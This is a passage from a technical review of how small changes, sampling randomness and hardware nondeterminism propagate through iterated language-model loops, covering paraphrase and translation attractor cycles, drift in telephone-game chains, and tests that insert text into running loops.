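|---|---|---|
| Fixed change, such as capitals | Repeated runs match, so any difference from the unperturbed run comes from the change | Repeated runs differ, so the tester needs many runs with the change and many without |
| Random change, such as new typos | Runs differ only because of the typos drawn | Runs differ because of both the typos and the sampling |

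A tester can separate the two sources of variation in the last cell by reusing one set of typos over many sampled runs, then trying other sets. The average alone isn't enough, as with the greedy and sampled code loops in EvaLooop.

### One change or twenty

*Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) separates single from repeated perturbations in a model that passes its internal state, rather than finished text, through the same layers many times. One protocol adds noise to the initial input, and another adds it at every loop.

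If the tester applies a random change every round, they must also decide whether to draw it once or redraw it each round. For example, they could pick a random persona and use it for all 20 rounds, or pick a new one each round. A persona used for all the rounds acts like a fixed change within a run, although it differs from run to run.

Repeating a change doesn't always add to its effect. Putting a text in capitals twice has the same effect as doing it once. But adding a quotation mark at the start each time can leave the text with 20 marks if the model copies the earlier ones faithfully.

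The order of changes can matter too. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives a different result. A tester who combines changes should apply them in the same order in every round, so that order doesn't become another variable.

### A simple model of how changes add up

A line of arithmetic shows why fixed and random changes can behave so differently. It is an illustration and not a law of language models. Let $x_t$ be how far a text has moved from its starting point on some scale, such as how certain it sounds:

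$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b + \text{noise}$$

Here $b$ is a fixed push in every round, and the noise is a random push with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each round also multiplies the existing deviation by $a$. At $a = 0.8$, a fifth of it is removed each round, as might happen if the original text remains in the model's input. At $a = 1$, it carries over unchanged. At $a = 1.1$, it grows by a tenth each round, as might happen if exaggerated text led the model to exaggerate further.

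Starting from zero, the shift and the random spread after $n$ rounds are

$$\text{shift} = b\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{n-1}), \qquad \text{spread} = s\sqrt{1 + a^2 + \dots + a^{2(n-1)}}.$$

The table gives the results after 20 rounds with $b = s = 0.1$. Each column assumes only one kind of push. For random pushes, the figure is the standard deviation across many runs.

| $a$ | Fixed push every round | Random push, drawn once and kept | Random push, redrawn every round | Single push of 0.1 before the first round |
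|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

At $a = 1$, the fixed pushes add up to 2.0 because they all point the same way. The redrawn pushes partly cancel, so their spread grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching 0.45. At $a = 0.8$, the fixed total levels off near 0.5 and the redrawn spread near 0.17.

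A random change that the tester draws once and keeps throughout a run has as much effect as a fixed one, because nothing cancels it within the run. Across many runs, these effects average out to zero. Reporting only the average could therefore make a random persona appear to have no effect, even if it greatly changed the output of every run.

In this model, whether a longer loop helps depends on $a$. At $a = 1$, the fixed shift keeps growing relative to the redrawn noise, so more rounds make a small bias easier to detect. At $a = 0.8$, the shift never exceeds three times the spread, so after about a dozen rounds a tester would learn more from extra runs than from extra rounds.

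### Where the analogy fails

Text consists of separate tokens, so it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. If the model's preferred token is much more probable than any other, a small disturbance to the probabilities leaves the text unchanged. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves this for greedy decoding when the noise is too small to change which token is most probable. Choosing the token discards the noise, so none of it passes to the next step. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, the same disturbance can change "may" to "will", and changing one token can change the answer.

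Some losses are also permanent, which can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose one in twenty random typo patterns makes a model drop a safety warning from a summary, and nothing restores the warning under the replace rule. If each run keeps the same pattern throughout, and harmless patterns stay harmless, 5% of runs lose the warning. If every round draws a new pattern, about 64% of runs lose it within 20 rounds ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Redrawing lets harmful patterns cancel in the arithmetic model, but here it gives each run 20 chances to draw one.

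Random changes can also be biased. A program that deletes a random 3% of the words picks different words each time, but it always shortens the text. If the model copied the rest faithfully, a 1,000-word report would have about 544 words left after 20 rounds, give or take 16, so the loss of length is almost as predictable as a fixed change.

Conversely, a change can have no average effect but still alter many answers. Tran describes a perturbation that swaps easily confused words in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Around 50 answers changed for each model, but accuracy hardly moved because the new mistakes and the accidental corrections nearly balanced. In a loop that stops at the first failure, as EvaLooop's does, only the mistakes would count, so a perturbation that looked harmless in a one-pass test would lower the pass rate.

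### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

The greedy column of the first table is based on the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. This is often untrue of hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with settings meant to remove all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

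The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. This gap compares the questions a model got right in at least one of the ten runs with those it got right in all ten, and no two runs differed by that much.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B, all now superseded. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), reports that longer outputs were less stable. Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results on the researchers' own machines with the usual speed optimisations turned off, so the model itself wasn't the source of the variation.

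In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a more specific explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the paper's example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at different times, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable.

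To test this, the company asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, the runs split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

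The fix slows the model down. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. That slowdown seems acceptable for an experiment that needs exact repeats, but the tester has to control the server to use the fix.

Rounding doesn't always matter, and Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined when it does. They made minute changes to the numbers that represent the input inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then compared the numbers that come out just before the model picks a token. They describe three kinds of region:

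- In constant regions, the output doesn't change at all.
- In chaotic regions, rounding errors dominate, and a minute change can cause a sudden jump.
- In signal-dominated regions, the change to the input is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors.

Most of the smallest steps had no effect, but a few caused jumps that were enormous relative to the step. The researchers then adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. On a fine grid of further changes, neighbouring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time. Using more digits moved the boundaries between the regions but didn't remove them.

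These were single passes through the model, with no text fed back, and the tie was artificial. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains the 23 to 31% failure rates that other studies report for systems of several agents. But they didn't run any such system, and agents can fail for many other reasons.

### Why a loop can enlarge small differences

Randomness that a one-pass test misses matters more in a loop, because the test usually scores only the answer while the loop feeds back the whole text. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions on a logic task, but exactly the same text for only 36.8%. The model would look almost perfectly stable in a one-pass test that scored only answers. In a replace loop, the ten runs would start round two from at least two different texts on most questions.

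When outputs are long, two greedy loops can diverge almost immediately. The most common of the 80 Feynman texts appeared only 78 times in 1,000 runs, so two runs chosen at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. Two loops built on that prompt would usually have different states after one round. After that, even perfectly repeatable hardware would not guarantee matching outputs, because the model would be receiving different inputs.

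In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, using Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. The agents kept their full history, so these were append loops with tool results added. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

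Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. In one set-up, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in ten supposedly identical evaluations. Some of this variation may come from the tools, since a command can take more or less time or return a different result, so it can't all be attributed to the hardware. Whatever the cause, anyone comparing two agents on one evaluation each would face the same uncertainty.

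Greedy decoding can also change the ability being measured. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For Devstral-2, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A tester who switches to greedy decoding to get cleaner results should check that the model still performs normally.

Differences can also disappear. If the next round summarises both Feynman texts as "born in New York in 1918", the two loops match again. Whether a difference lasts depends on the task and the update rule, much as the deviation in the simple model depends on $a$. Because greedy loops can end with different texts by chance, a tester needs to measure their noise floor too.

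### Adding a random string to the prompt

With the repeatable software, every loop that began with the Feynman prompt would follow a single text, so the tester wouldn't find out where the other 79 texts might have led. A tester can get some variety back by making a small random change to the input, while still using greedy decoding.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, uses a method called seed injection. In each trial, the researchers appended a new random string of 64 letters and digits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and marked the string as something to ignore. They estimate that this varies the output about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, without the risk that an unlucky token will spoil the answer's format. Their consistency tests didn't include higher temperatures, so the estimate needs checking before use.

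The study used nine models to judge, for example, whether a response was safe. It compared ten trials with different strings to ten trials with identical prompts. The table shows how often the verdict changed for five of the models.

| Model | New random string each time | Identical prompt each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
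| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.8% | 11.7% |

Averaged over all nine models, the verdict changed in 6.8% of the trials with new strings and 4.9% of those with identical prompts, so most of the instability occurred even without an added string. The strings seem to have caused almost none of Grok's changes, but without the identical trials, a tester might have attributed nearly all of them to the strings.

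The figures for identical prompts reflect more than hardware. The researchers used temperature zero where a model accepted the setting and the default temperature where it didn't, so some models may have been sampling. They also deliberately chose borderline cases, which probably raised the rates.

Seed injection in this study was a repeated one-pass test, with no verdict fed into the next trial. Seed injection would be easy to add to a loop as long as the string stays in the instruction. If the string went into the state, an append loop would accumulate 20 strings in 20 rounds, and in a replace loop the model might copy the string into its output. The tester would also have to choose between using one string for the whole run and a new one each round.

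### Are all perturbations just noise?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to saying, in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, that every kind of perturbation has the same effect, which would mean the choice between them matters little. They gave nine open-weight models questions from six datasets in 24 versions. The versions combined two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings: no noise, each space replaced with another character such as a tab, or a random string added at both ends.

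About 70% of the researchers' statistical tests showed no significant effect on accuracy, and the effects in the rest explained at most 0.5% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that different perturbations are largely equivalent and may simply be different ways of adding noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because 0.5% of the variation is larger than it sounds. Most of the variation in right-or-wrong scores comes from some questions being harder than others. On RewardBench, where the models averaged 73%, an effect of that size means accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across the prompt variations. Averages across models can also hide large individual effects. For example, one of Fang and colleagues' coding models failed almost completely when its prompts had headings. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) likewise argues that existing tests give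 limited evidence on whether different kinds of corruption share their effects.

The study suggests where a loop is likely to absorb noise. The models classified IMDB film reviews with 95 to 97% accuracy and gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a review in 81 to 94% of cases. Agreement was much lower on harder datasets. When many versions of an input lead to the same output, the small differences between them vanish, as they do in the simple model when $a$ is below 1. But a one-word classification of a film review can vary far less than a paraphrase can.

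Two perturbations that lower one-pass accuracy by the same amount may behave differently in a loop. In the simple model, the fixed push and the random push were the same size in round one, but by round 20 the fixed push had moved the text more than four times as far. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran a one-pass test, which can't detect this difference.

### Keeping the noise or redrawing it

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) directly compares kept and redrawn noise in diffusion language models, which start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The paper studies these models for use on analog chips, which save energy but slightly distort a model's weights. The diffusion models lost less accuracy from this distortion than left-to-right models did.

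One possible explanation was that errors from different rounds cancelled out. To test this, the researchers used the same random distortion in every round of some runs and drew a new one each round in others. If cancelling explained the result, the runs with redrawn distortion should have done better, but they had no consistent advantage.

This differs from the simple model, where redrawing greatly reduced the spread. The distortion changes the weights, so even a fixed one may push different words in different directions, unlike the constant push $b$. Each redraw is also another chance to produce a wrong word that stays in the text, as with the lost safety warning.

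Feng and colleagues found better support for a different explanation, that diffusion models can leave uncertain words open until more of the text is in place. They forced a small model to choose a word and measured how far its later output diverged. Forcing the choice at round eight instead of at the start cut the mismatch from 0.835 to 0.265. In tests that ran part of LLaDA-8B on the chips, raising the number of rounds from 64 to 512 cut the relative loss of accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.4% to 3.9%.

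More rounds would probably not help a paraphrase loop in the same way. The diffusion model uses all its rounds to revise a single unfinished answer, while a replace loop finalizes every word at the end of each round.

To compare fixed and redrawn noise in a loop over whole texts, a tester could use seed injection, giving each run in one half its own string to keep throughout and each run in the other half a new string every round. The tester should report both how much the final texts differ and what share of runs lost a given fact. If the final texts differ more among the runs that kept their strings, the effect of repeating a string is adding up over rounds. If more of the runs with redrawn strings lose the fact, the main danger is a single bad round that the loop can't undo.

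## Paraphrase and translation loops with and without randomness

In most experiments, a paraphrase loop returns to earlier wordings within a few rounds, either exactly or with small differences, even though a sentence can be reworded in many ways. How soon this happens depends on the decoding method, the instruction and what the tester counts as a repeat.

### Why a greedy loop has to repeat

Under the replace rule, each text in a greedy loop depends only on the one before it. Every model has a maximum output length, so the number of possible texts is finite and the loop must eventually repeat one. From then on, it keeps producing the same texts in the same order. This repeating sequence is an attractor, called a fixed point if it contains one text and a cycle if it contains several.

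This guarantee gives no useful time limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. If a model mapped each string to another one picked at random, the first repeat would typically take about $10^{50}$ rounds. Real loops often repeat within a few rounds because models turn many sentences into the same few paraphrases. Under the append rule, the state can't repeat while it is still growing.

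In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) started loops with greedy decoding from the sentence "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start" in the first round, changed it back in the second, and kept alternating. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "The story commences with a prologue", then "The narrative begins with a prologue", and kept alternating between those two sentences, neither of which has the original "we".

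The first recurrence time is the first round whose output exactly matches any earlier text in the run. Here it is 2 for Qwen, whose second output matches the original text, and 3 for Llama, whose third output matches its first.

### What changes when each step is a random draw

With sampling, the same sentence can lead to different paraphrases. The loop is then a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. If the loop returns to an earlier sentence, it can continue differently, so a first recurrence may be a coincidence.

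In a loop with randomness, the counterpart of a greedy cycle is a recurrent set, a group of texts that the loop keeps revisiting and can't leave once it has entered. The set may contain just two sentences, or too many for any run of practical length to visit them all.

Small recurrent sets are possible partly because top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, a token with a probability above 90% is the only one left to choose. If every token in a sentence is this likely, the model writes the same sentence every time even though it is sampling. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B was still alternating between "begin" and "start" after 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.7.

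With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B kept elaborating. By round 50, its five-word sentence had grown to 36 words and described the prologue as "laying a solid foundation that enables subsequent events to unfold". The loop produced many new sentences by adding claims that weren't in the original, so a high count of distinct sentences doesn't necessarily mean the paraphrases are good.

### Counting distinct sentences

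For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues took the first sentences of 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini rephrased each sentence for 50 rounds, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling. Greedy loops usually began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences after a few rounds, while sampled loops produced many more distinct sentences in all three collections.

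To find out whether sampled loops settle eventually, the researchers extended GPT-4o-mini's runs to 500 rounds.

| GPT-4o-mini with sampling | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences after 50 rounds, mean | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 rounds, mean | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 rounds, median | 90 | 71.5 | 125 |
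| Loops with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Loops with at most three distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

About 50% to 60% of the first 50 outputs were new. Over the next 450 rounds, the share fell to about 18% for scripts and summaries and 29% for news. Most loops therefore kept producing new sentences, but less and less often. Any difference in characters makes a sentence new, so some later sentences may differ from earlier ones by only a comma.

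Most of these loops had a core of sentences, about ten on average, that each came up at least five times in the first 250 rounds. The researchers estimated that these sentences would take up 62 to 74% of a loop's time in the long run. That estimate is rough, because it predicted the second half of the runs slightly worse than reusing the frequencies from the first half did, which suggests that the loops hadn't settled.

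The number of distinct outputs also depends on the starting sentence. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling, each extra word in the first sentence of a book summary was associated with about one more distinct output over 50 rounds. The association was weaker for news and film scripts, and when Llama used greedy decoding on scripts, longer starting sentences led to slightly fewer distinct outputs.

Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one prompt throughout, but exact repeats still occurred. They also occurred when GPT-4o-mini took turns with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In such a loop, a repeated sentence counts as a true return only if it appears at the same point in the schedule, because another prompt or model may produce a different next sentence.

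Geng and colleagues ran 450 paragraphs through GPT-4o-mini for 50 rounds with sampling, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated. The runs averaged 26.7 distinct sentences per original sentence for book summaries, 19.7 for scripts and 24.2 for news, roughly the same as when the model was given single sentences. So the model doesn't seem to vary a sentence much more when it is part of a paragraph. Paragraphs repeat less because all their sentences have to match at once. If each of five sentences independently had a 50% chance of matching an earlier version, the whole paragraph would match only about 3% of the time. Some sentences hardly changed, and "Sue now has two children and is expecting a third" appeared 46 times in 50 rounds.

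### Similar to the text two rounds back

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that paraphrase loops kept cycling even with sampling. They had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. The two-step periodicity score is

$$\text{periodicity} = 1 - \frac{d(T_1, T_3) + d(T_2, T_4) + \dots + d(T_{n-2}, T_n)}{n-2},$$

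where $T_1$ is the text after the first round, $T_2$ the text after the second, and so on up to the last round, $n$. The distance $d$ is the smallest number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means that every text exactly matched the one two rounds before.

Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, Mistral 7B 0.71, Llama 3 8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. All of these models are now old.

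The score alone can't identify a cycle, because a loop that copies its input also scores 1. A tester also needs the similarity to the previous text. The table shows invented values for four kinds of loop.

| Kind of loop | Similarity to previous text | Similarity to text two rounds back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact two-step cycle | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Two-step cycle with small variations | 0.60 | 0.85 |
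| Slow drift | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The slow drift would score higher than all six models despite having no cycle. Wang and colleagues have the extra evidence for a cycle: they compared every round with every other and found that the even rounds resembled each other, as did the odd rounds.

Translation scored 0.87, the highest of the five tasks they tried on paragraphs, but one round translated English into Chinese and the next translated it back. Texts two rounds apart were therefore in the same language by design. The score shows that a round trip changed little, which is close to a fixed point in the terms used here.

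### Why the cycle has two steps

A model told to paraphrase a text must keep the meaning but change the words, so it can't return the text unchanged. It can return the previous version, because a sentence is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. If the model tends to choose that earlier wording, the loop alternates between the two versions. Consistent with this explanation, Wang and colleagues found that as the rounds went on, each text became easier to predict from both the one before it and the one after it.

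They also tried showing the model both the current and previous paraphrases and requiring the new version to differ from both. The loop then settled into a cycle of three texts. With two texts ruled out, the version from three rounds back is the most recent one still allowed.

By the same reasoning, a model that is allowed to leave the text unchanged should reach a fixed point, and a task that doesn't preserve meaning may never settle. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing settled into stable groups of similar texts, while repeated negation by the same model did not. Kaplanski also classed a loop in which each paraphrase replaced the previous text as a two-step cycle.

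### Trying to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of randomness, including changing a random 5% of the text after every round. The periodicity score was 0.77 without these edits, 0.73 with synonym replacements, 0.66 with random insertions or deletions, and 0.62 with word-order swaps. The loop absorbed much of the disturbance, as the simple model of adding changes does when $a$ is below 1.

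Some of the fall may come from the edits themselves. If the scores compare texts after editing, two versions that were each edited separately by 5% could differ by up to about 10% even if the model didn't react to the edits. A tester can avoid this by scoring each output before editing it.

The two-step pattern persisted when each round used one of four paraphrase prompts chosen at random, and when the rounds alternated among four models. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made the texts differ more, but even and odd rounds still formed separate groups. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense.

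Instructing the model to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. With this instruction, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, so the cycle was weaker but still present.

### Exact repeats and near repeats

The two studies seem to disagree about randomness mostly because they counted different things. Geng and colleagues found that sampling delays repetition, sometimes beyond 500 rounds, while Wang and colleagues found that it hardly disturbs the cycle.

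In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In round seven the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", in round eight it "acts as a protection", and in round nine it "serves as a safeguard" again. Rounds seven and nine are identical except that "a majority" has become "a simple majority". Geng and colleagues' method would count round nine as a new sentence, although it is 94% the same as round seven by edit distance.

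The loops also differed in how random they were. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, but they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. Suppose a model's most probable paraphrase has a 20% chance of coming up in a single draw. In ten independent draws, it would come up at least once 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), and the loop would select it. The default loop was therefore much closer to greedy decoding than ordinary sampling at 0.6 would be. When the researchers chose among the candidates at random, the periodicity fell with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least probable candidate also reduced periodicity but damaged the meaning more.

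Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested the same loops for both exact and approximate repeats. GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. A repeat was exact if a revision changed nothing, and approximate if two revisions in a row had an edit distance below 2% and a change in word count below 3%.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
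|---|---|---|
| Loops with an exact repeat | 100% | 94% |
| Average time to the first exact repeat | 2.60 rounds | 4.66 rounds |
| Loops with approximate convergence | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to approximate convergence | 1.38 rounds | 2.42 rounds |
| Loops unchanged in the last round | 92% | 56% |

Sampling delayed exact repeats but didn't prevent approximate convergence. The last row also shows that an unchanged revision isn't always a fixed point. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 loops had an exact repeat at some stage, but only 28 were unchanged in the final round, so at least 19 had started changing again. Four loops did the same at temperature 0. A deterministic function can't change a text it has already returned unchanged, so these four cases seem to come from slight nondeterminism in hosted models.

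GPT-5.5 had instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms, which pushed these loops strongly towards stability. Their convergence times shouldn't be compared with those of loops that require new wording every round.

Texts can also repeat in structure while their details change. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alter small programs 300 times in a row at a temperature of 1. They compared the programs both in full and as skeletons, in which the same placeholder replaces every action, such as turning left or moving forward. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared, and most of the variation was in details such as left and right. A conventional program that replaced random parts of the code didn't converge in a comparable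 way, so the small programming language can't fully explain the repetition.

### The telephone game

Properties such as tone can stabilize even when the wording keeps changing. Perez and colleagues measured this in their 50-step chains by comparing each starting text with the final one. Six models rephrased, took inspiration from or continued the text at a temperature of 0.8, with five chains for each starting text.

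For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line, $\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the whole chain would bring the property ever closer to $I/(1-s)$, which they call the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. For example, if the line for positivity, on a scale from –1 to 1, were $0.3 + 0.4 \times \text{initial}$, the position would be 0.5 and the strength 0.6. A text that starts at –1 would reach –0.1 after one chain and 0.26 after a second.

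Tasks that gave the model more freedom had stronger attractors. Attractor strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it (95% interval), and taking inspiration from a text fell between the two. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, 0.24 to 0.47 stronger than that of length, and toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. For Llama 3 8B, higher temperatures strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing, where the model already had much freedom.

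One starting text was an angry message that began "You are certainly no friend of mine" and ended with a string of insults. After GPT-3.5 had continued the text 50 times, it was a tribute to a dead friend. When GPT-3.5 instead rephrased the message 50 times, the result was still a complaint about the same quarrel, but it opened with "I need to end our friendship", although the original had denied any friendship.

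The ranking of models could also change along the chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

The strength figure has a weakness: a slope near zero shows only that the final value doesn't depend on the starting value, and the final values may still be far apart. In the two Llama 3 models, positivity split into two groups, and a single attractor position between them might not describe either group. Testers should plot the final values before relying on the fitted line.

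Testers comparing instructions should also not treat rounds as independent observations, since each text depends on the last. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) accounts for this in a 15-step telephone game with GPT-3.5 by using a statistical model that groups rounds by chain.

### Translation there and back

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to translate documents from English into another language and back 100 times. The documents were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 from each of three collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then broke each result into single facts and checked them against the original, giving a factuality score between 0 and 1.

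French, German and Dutch preserved the most, and Thai the least. On news articles, Llama's average change in factuality per round was –0.004 through French and –0.018 through Thai. Mistral's was –0.007 and –0.038. These averages can be used to rank languages, but multiplying them by the number of rounds doesn't give the total loss. At –0.038 per round, the score would reach zero by round 27 of 100, so the averages must give extra weight to the steep early losses.

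Translation chains through several languages can lose factuality early. In one that went from English through four other languages and back, with each step assigned at random to Llama or Mistral, factuality fell to 0.054 by round 10 and 0.04 by round 100, so almost all the loss came in the first tenth of the run.

The evidence that mixing models adds distortion is weaker. On the Thai route, the mixed chain's average of –0.035 was between the averages of the two models alone. On the French route, it was –0.007, the same as Mistral's. Both results are roughly what one would expect if most of the distortion came from the weaker model's turns.

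Temperature mattered more in the translation loops than in the paraphrase cycles. In one test, Llama repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back. Near temperature zero, factuality dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling after 100 rounds. One article reported that the European football association had fined two national associations because crowds booed the anthems at a match. The version near temperature zero kept this explanation. In the version at 0.75, the anthems themselves had been "deemed offensive", and the version at 1 mentioned only unspecified "incidents" before the match.

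A single ambiguous word can change a sentence's meaning in a translation loop. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions" into French and back. The French verb was correctly in the present tense, but the model translated it as "read", which can also be the past tense in English. In the next round, it chose a past tense in French, and the present tense did not return in the rounds shown. After that, the sentence only switched between "mix" and "mixture". Google Translate, which nearly always gives the same output for the same input, produced fewer distinct sentences in these loops than GPT-4o-mini did with sampling.

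Newer models still have trouble with less common languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that leading open-weight models scored above 88 out of 100 on sequences of widely used languages but below 50 on languages with little training data. Translators usually consider a translation that scores under 80 to need human review. Each text went through its sequence only once, so these scores don't show whether the loss of meaning would level off or continue over many rounds.

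### Stable and wrong

Once a loop has settled, comparing each text with the previous one shows almost no change, whether or not the text is accurate. The Qwen loop that alternates between "begin" and "start" is merely repetitive, but the Thai translations introduced errors. A story about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell on a car worth £50,000 had become one about a bus by round 10. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. At round 100, the bus had become a small car, but the invented compensation and explosion remained.

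Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what a text has lost by the time it settles. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article containing 26 details and had it pass on "the important parts" 100 times in each of 100 separate chains, at a temperature of 1. On average, 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 rounds, after which the number stayed near nine. Names tended to survive, while quotations, hedges and the sources of claims disappeared. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

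Some of this loss was to be expected, since the instruction called for a selection. But anyone who began measuring at round 20 would have wrongly concluded that the chain preserved its content very well, because the loss had levelled off by then.

In a related test, texts that began with different levels of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. Testing only cautious texts could therefore suggest that the loop always exaggerates, or the opposite if all the texts were confident. A test of drift needs both kinds of starting text and a comparison of every round with the original as well as with the previous round.

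Human readers may not notice the loss either. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either original texts or versions from the end of the chains. Readers rated the processed versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

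## Injecting text into a running loop and subtracting chance divergence

Running a loop undisturbed shows where its text settles. To find out how firmly it stays there, a tester can insert a passage into the settled loop and follow it for more rounds. Sampled loops can also end differently by chance, so the tester has to compare the result with the noise floor.

Tacheny's *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) classified undisturbed loops as contractive if they settled into a lasting group of similar texts, and as exploratory if they kept making large moves. The wording of the instruction determined which kind of loop resulted. Kaplanski then measured how much inserted text it takes to move a loop, and whether the loop stays moved.

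### Thirty rounds with an interruption

Kaplanski's main experiment, published in spring 2026, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, at a temperature of 0.8. The model received an opening text and an instruction to continue it naturally. An append loop added each output, about 600 characters long, to the text so far. The 50 openings came from five families, including philosophical, practical and emotional prompts. Each opening had four undisturbed runs and four runs at each of eight insertion sizes, for 1,800 runs in total.

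In round 15 of rounds numbered 0 to 29, a passage of 20 to 400 tokens (roughly 15 to 300 words) replaced the model's output. Other experiments used as few as 5 tokens or as many as 3,000. The passage usually came from another run of the same kind of loop. Kaplanski describes it as on-topic, but it came from a different family of openings, so it resembled the loop mostly in style.

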